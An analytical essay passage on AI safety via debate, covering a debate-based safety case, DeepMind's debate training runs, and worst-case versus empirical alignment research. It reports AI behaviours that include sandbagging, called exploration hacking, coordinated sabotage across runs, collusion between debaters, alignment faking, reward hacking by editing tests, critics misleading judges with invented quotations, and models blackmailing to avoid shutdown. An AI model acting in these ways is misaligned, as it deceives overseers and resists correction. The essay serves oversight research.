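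1. **Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.** Neither debater should be able to do much better by playing differently. Stable results aren't enough to show this, because a model might deliberately avoid a winning move so that training never reinforces it. For example, it might not use a counterargument that it would rather people didn't know about. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One possible test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against it. But nobody knows how to get a reliable guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap.
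2. **Playing well means being right.** When both debaters play well, the agent's error rate should stay below a known limit. This requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat, questions whose answers don't depend on tiny errors, and judges without large systematic biases. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts. They also worry about truths that researchers know from experience but can't defend step by step, and about false arguments in which a word changes its meaning between subclaims.
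3. **The agent stays that way in use.** The developer would keep debating the agent's answers and actions after deployment and regularly retrain it on the verdicts. It would have to show that the retraining was frequent enough and properly set up. In a setting where one mistake could be disastrous, retraining comes too late. The developer would then need evidence that the agent wasn't merely pretending to be aligned during training.
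4. **The remaining errors cannot do unacceptable harm.** The developer has to estimate how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take and show that the agent can't get away with that many. Here the missing evidence is a detailed study of how sabotage could happen, including through statements that are true but misleading. The estimate could also go out of date as further training makes the agent more capable.

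The last claim depends on how the bad actions are spread across runs. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the agent takes 1,000 actions before each reset, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent would average about ten bad actions per run, and if they occurred at random, the chance of reaching 30 would be less than one in a million. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in two runs and take all 30 bad actions in the third, with the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore need each run to be isolated from the others, so that the agent can't coordinate across resets.

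They also propose a formula for the total harm over many decisions. If L is the most harm that one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions and ε′ is the error rate that debate training leaves, then the total is at most roughly

L · k · √T + L · ε′ · T

Dividing by T gives the average harm per decision. The first part shrinks as the agent makes more decisions, because retraining corrects it, but the second stays at L · ε′ however long the agent runs. If the error rate ε′ is 1%, the bound on average harm never falls below 1% of L, the worst harm a single decision can cause. That may be tolerable for an agent confined to a data centre, where L is small, but not for one that could cause a catastrophe with a single action.

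As an extra check, a version of the model would debate each finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. If each debate had an independent 80% chance of catching a false paper, five debates would miss about one in 3,000 false papers. Real debates would not be independent, though, because an argument that fools the judge once would probably fool it again. Repeating the debate therefore protects much better against random errors than against errors that recur in every debate.

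Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was not strong with 2025 techniques. Since then, theorists have published and corrected the proof for prover-estimator debate, and DeepMind's players have reached fairly stable win rates, which is the easier part of the first claim. The guarantee against exploration hacking and the evidence about human judges are still missing. Buhl and colleagues did not think the argument had to rest on debate alone. A developer could combine debate with tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, so that a flaw in one method would not defeat the whole argument.

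The sketch also leaves out questions that involve value judgements. Michael argues that debate would not settle those even if it worked. An overseer can judge whether a model followed an instruction, but the person who gave the instruction may not have managed to say what they wanted, or may have wanted something they would reject after thinking about it. Michael therefore rejects the argument that a truthful model must be aligned because people could ask it what to do.

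Developers don't need any of this before they use debate to get better answers. RLHF came into general use without a safety case of this kind.

### Why DeepMind expects more AI judges

Kenton and colleagues think developers will increasingly rely on AI judges, whether or not they adopt debate. Nearly every task has some part that no program can score. A coding agent can pass all the tests and still write code that is hard to maintain, or pass them without doing what the user wanted. Writing quality and open-ended research are even harder to check automatically.

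People can't fill the gap, because the work is becoming too long for them to read. A single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reinforcement learning requires judgments on a large number of attempts.

The researchers therefore expect each generation of models to supply the rewards for training the next. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, but would not judge individual answers. Part of this has already happened, since Grok 4.20's training uses an AI judge to penalise bad behaviour.

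If Kenton and colleagues are right, a judge's mistakes could affect a model's general behavior as well as the quality of its answers. Their example is a coding agent that finds it can edit the tests that grade its work. If training rewards such edits often enough, the agent might learn that any means of getting a high score is acceptable, and apply that lesson elsewhere. They see preventing this as the main purpose of debate training, ahead of using it on special exercises in honesty. They plan to test it next on tasks that no program can score.

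## What the record shows about worst-case proposals

Debate began with a theorem about dishonest debaters with unlimited computing power. By 2026 it had become a way to stop a language model from fooling its AI judge. This change bears on the wider question in safety research of whether designing for the worst case leads to methods that developers can use.

### How far debate was a worst-case proposal

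Debate was only partly a worst-case proposal. The 2018 theorem holds against the strongest possible dishonest debater, but it assumes an equally strong honest debater and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues left two questions to experiments: whether people judge well enough and whether training leads to good play.

Debate's inventors also wanted different things from it. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano said that Irving had never worried as much as he did about the gaps in the theory. He thought this was partly because Irving wanted something "good enough to work in practice".

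By Christiano's own standard, debate had failed by 2021. In his essay, Christiano imagines an AI system that learns how the physical world works from a huge amount of video and can then predict things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. The search that produced this knowledge was too large to repeat or memorise, so debaters cannot break it into steps for a judge. A developer who refuses to use the predictions falls behind competitors, but using them carries the same risk of camera tampering as in his example of plain human feedback. Christiano found this story plausible enough to look for other designs.

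### The case for designing against the worst case

Christiano's argument starts from how little anyone knows about future models. Most safety techniques depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how this changes with scale. He thought it should be possible to avoid building a deceptive model "regardless of how the empirical facts shake out". He put the chance of finding a method that seems to do this at 25–50%.

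He also saw practical advantages. Thinking of a way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than measuring how it behaves. Researchers can work with simple, extreme cases, because the method has to work in those too. A method that works in the worst case doesn't depend on a forecast of what AI will look like. If no method works, the simple cases where every design fails would at least show where the difficulty lies.

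In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris adds an argument about where effort counts most. Suppose the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety research advances. If that chance is currently p, the benefit of a little more progress is proportional to

p · (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when the odds are even and about 0.01 when success is 99% likely, so the same work does about 25 times as much good in the first case. People who expect things to go well should work on scenarios worse than they expect. The argument supports pessimistic assumptions only for these optimists, because it favours better-than-expected scenarios for people who expect disaster.

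One reader of Christiano's essay worried that solutions designed for toy cases would work only on toy cases. Christiano had partly anticipated this in the essay. He accepted that a technique could work on simple kinds of reasoning and still fail on complicated ones, but he doubted that a technique that fails on the simple kinds would succeed on the complicated ones.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why Christiano wasn't more pessimistic, given that cryptographic systems with security proofs have still had holes. Christiano replied that for almost any real system with such a proof, he expected he could describe an attack the proof doesn't cover. Debate fits that description, because its theorem covers every lie a debater could tell but not a judge who prefers longer arguments.

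Christiano never offered theory as a replacement for experiments. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm, he thought "applied investments are likely to ultimately dwarf the theoretical investments". He thought there was a roughly 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming. He also wanted experiments to measure what theory leaves open, such as whether a safe method needs 1.01 times the resources of an unsafe one or 101 times.

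### The case for starting from current models

Google DeepMind's safety researchers weighed the same trade-off and reached the opposite conclusion. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accept that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but find it "unclear that they will be ready in time". They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can quickly add to existing training. They also expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps, as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, a safety approach has to handle the next few increases in scale, and researchers can test it at each one, but it "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems".

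Jan Leike, who developed RLHF with Christiano and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, bases his argument on results in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). Anthropic measures a model's behaviour by having one AI agent try to provoke it into misbehaving and another model grade what happens. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal over six months of 2025. Most of the models that worried Leike early that year had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made some training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and reward-model data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike concluded that "simple interventions are very effective". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* adds that developers build many successive versions, so researchers don't have to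 get alignment right on the first try.

Leike admits that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. His team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard tasks that no program can score, and made little progress. Debate is meant for those tasks, so the best evidence for starting from current models comes from settings where debate is least needed.

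The two positions are closer than their labels make them seem, and they differ mostly over what to work on first. Christiano told commenters that his optimism rested less on new alignment techniques than on the chance that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had changed the situation. Shah and colleagues design monitoring and access controls by treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, a pessimistic assumption taken from computer security.

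### What debate gave up on the way to practice

The human judge was the first part of the 2018 plan to be dropped. In that plan, a model judge would learn from human verdicts, and developers could check it by showing people the same debates. DeepMind used an off-the-shelf model instead. This matters little for mathematics problems, where developers can check the judge against the correct answers, but on questions of value it removes the main link between the judge's verdicts and what people think.

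Carro and colleagues take the mixed results of their model judges as a warning about fully automated training. But the benefit to their human judges may be narrow. When they asked people about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a change that chance could easily explain.

The unlimited opponent became a copy of the same model, limited to 150 words, and its incentives changed too. In the 2018 game, both debaters could defend the true answer, and Irving and colleagues saw it as a strength that the game rewarded neither for fooling the judge. DeepMind's critic gets a higher reward whenever the solution loses, so when the solution is correct, it can gain only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues accept this and compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty.

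After the discovery of obfuscated arguments, debate's theoretical guarantee covered only what a debater could prove in writing. Later protocols restored part of the guarantee for stable arguments. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its research agenda that, because of obfuscated arguments, theory predicts debate "will not converge to approximate honesty". DeepMind's runs didn't use any of the protocols that come with theorems. Reward hacking fell in those runs, but it was measured on only one kind of mathematics problem. The result is useful evidence about ordinary training, but it gives no assurance against a model that is looking for cases where debate fails.

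DeepMind also assumes that its models are "initially not so misaligned that they collude", since debaters that cared about something besides winning could still help each other. Irving and colleagues had already seen a weakness in relying on this. Debate could be safe because debaters stay honest throughout training, or because it corrects one that suddenly defects. If only the first were true, they warned, safety probably wouldn't survive a large disturbance.

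The assumption that models won't collude moves debate furthest from the worst case. Better judges might make the word limit unnecessary, and developers could bring people back to judge a sample of debates, but a method that relies on this assumption no longer covers the most dangerous model. By Shlegeris's reasoning, the assumption is fair at the start of training, when the risk depends on how common colluding models are. It is much less safe if earlier training has already produced a schemer.

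### Obstacles foreseen and obstacles met

The 2018 paper discussed its own possible failures at such length that later experiments can serve as a test of its foresight:

| Obstacle | Expectation in 2018 | Later experience |
|---|---|---|
| Biased judges | People may favour arguments for what they already believe | Length and style also sway judges, human and model |
| Limited computation | Real debaters may fall short of optimal play | People built arguments whose flaw neither debater could find |
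| Cost | Debaters may need more computation and end up weaker | Training was slower, but answers were better than with an AI judge alone |
| Unequal roles | Speaking first or second may be an advantage | The critic gains from seeing the solution first |
| Unstable training | Debaters may forget how to expose lies | DeepMind saw no clear cycling |
| Showy argument | Good play should avoid "misleading salesmanship" | Critics used capital letters, bold type and invented quotations |

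The prediction about biased judges has the most direct support. Liu and colleagues had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement. The rewrites added length, jargon or logical fallacies, or anchored the judge on an early piece of information. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

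The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise even debate, that side would win about 59% of the time. Of the four techniques, adding length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a randomly chosen trick would probably have a smaller effect. Training would select for effective tricks much more strongly. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel, but this is less likely in DeepMind's format, where the two players have different roles.

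The problem of limited computation was also known early. Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising it years before their own experiments. Those experiments added evidence of how often a dishonest person could exploit it in ordinary language.

Irving and colleagues even proposed a remedy for unequal roles: a handicap like komi in Go, which gives the second player 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second. DeepMind's word limit acts as such a handicap, although the researchers introduced it after watching the critic take over.

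Showy argument is the clearest example of a problem the 2018 proposal failed to anticipate. Its rules called for short statements, which would have prevented the worst of DeepMind's early runs, but Irving and colleagues wanted them partly because they feared a powerful AI might manipulate a person psychologically. They didn't foresee a critic that won by writing more than its opponent, and a word limit wouldn't stop a critic from using capital letters.

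"AI safety via debate" suggested another remedy that may have worked against its purpose. It warned that a losing debater might gamble on misleading claims, as a losing Go player starts a risky fight, and suggested graded scores to discourage this. DeepMind also used graded rewards, and its critic learned to quibble. A critic that wins two of the judge's eight votes by quibbling about wording receives a reward of 0.25, but would receive nothing under majority rule.

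The best predictions came from asking what a strong debater could exploit or would be unable to compute. The theory modelled the judge as a procedure that never errs, so it could not show which mistake a real judge would make first. Shlegeris's distinction helps explain why the pessimism about judges proved right even for ordinary models. Reinforcement learning selects for whatever raises the reward, including exploiting the judge's mistakes, though it does not select for an intent to deceive people. The judge therefore faces something like an adversary even when no model is scheming.

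### Three readings

The harshest reading of the record is that worst-case thinking was a poor route to usable methods. The best evidence for this is RLHF, because Christiano himself uses plain human feedback as an example of a method that fails in the worst case. He, Amodei and others published RLHF in 2017, a year before debate. By 2022 Anthropic was building Constitutional AI on it, and Liu and colleagues credit it with a central role in making language models respond to instructions. DeepMind's debate runs also depended on a word limit and a lower learning rate, which the researchers found by trial and error. In the one published attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate, the models learned little.

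The comparison with RLHF is uneven, however, because the models of 2017 were good enough for RLHF, which only required a person to recognise a backflip, whereas debate needed models that could argue. RLHF also spread without solving the problem that debate addresses. If worst-case theory were simply the wrong starting point, work on current models should have done better on tasks that nobody can easily check, but Leike reports little progress on them.

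A kinder reading is that debate was proposed too early. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that natural-language debate between models would have to wait. Anthropic's 2023 experiments showed no clear benefit from better debaters. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues described their work as the first in which training debaters made a judge more accurate. In 2026 DeepMind used debate to improve a model's own answers. One would expect this sequence if debate needed more capable models to work.

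But each of these teams also changed the method, so the sequence doesn't isolate the effect of model capability. Better models also don't automatically produce better debates. Arnesen and colleagues expect improvement only if models' skill at refuting arguments keeps up with their skill at making them, and a more capable critic may also be better at fooling the judge. The explanation is also too convenient, because supporters of any method that hasn't worked can say it needs better models, and this claim is testable only if they specify how good the models must be.

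The remaining possibility is that the worst-case work was useful for the problems it found and the experiments it framed, even though it produced no finished method. Obfuscated arguments are the best example. OpenAI's researchers found them because they were looking for any dishonest strategy that kept winning. A team seeking only better average accuracy might have stopped once the results looked encouraging. The gaps that Buhl and colleagues listed in their safety case became a research agenda at the AI Security Institute. Some researchers also worked on both theory and experiments, including Jonah Brown-Cohen, who worked on the later theorems and DeepMind's training runs.

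Funders still back this kind of work. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence, and he has announced a $160 million grant to it from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He told the podcast's host, Tom Reed, that he thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all include some version of scalable oversight in their plans for misaligned superintelligence, along with character training and a lot of monitoring. The ideas still have supporters, but that is much weaker evidence for them than a working method would be.

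The main objection is that nobody knows what researchers would have found without the theory. Having a second model criticise an answer is an obvious idea, and DeepMind discovered its most damaging practical problem, long-winded critics, by running the training. No one has yet seen obfuscated arguments emerge from training models against each other, so this problem, the most important discovery of the worst-case work, may matter less than its discoverers feared.

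Even so, this reading fits the record best. It accounts for the predictions that came true without assuming that the engineering details came from the theory, which they plainly didn't. The need for capable models explains part of the delay. The harsh reading is right about the engineering details but wrong about where the research questions came from. It is unclear how far any of this applies to other worst-case proposals, because debate is a single case and its inventors designed only half of it for the worst case. RLHF is a second case, but it differs from debate in both its assumptions and the difficulty of its task, so comparing them can't show which difference made RLHF easier to adopt.
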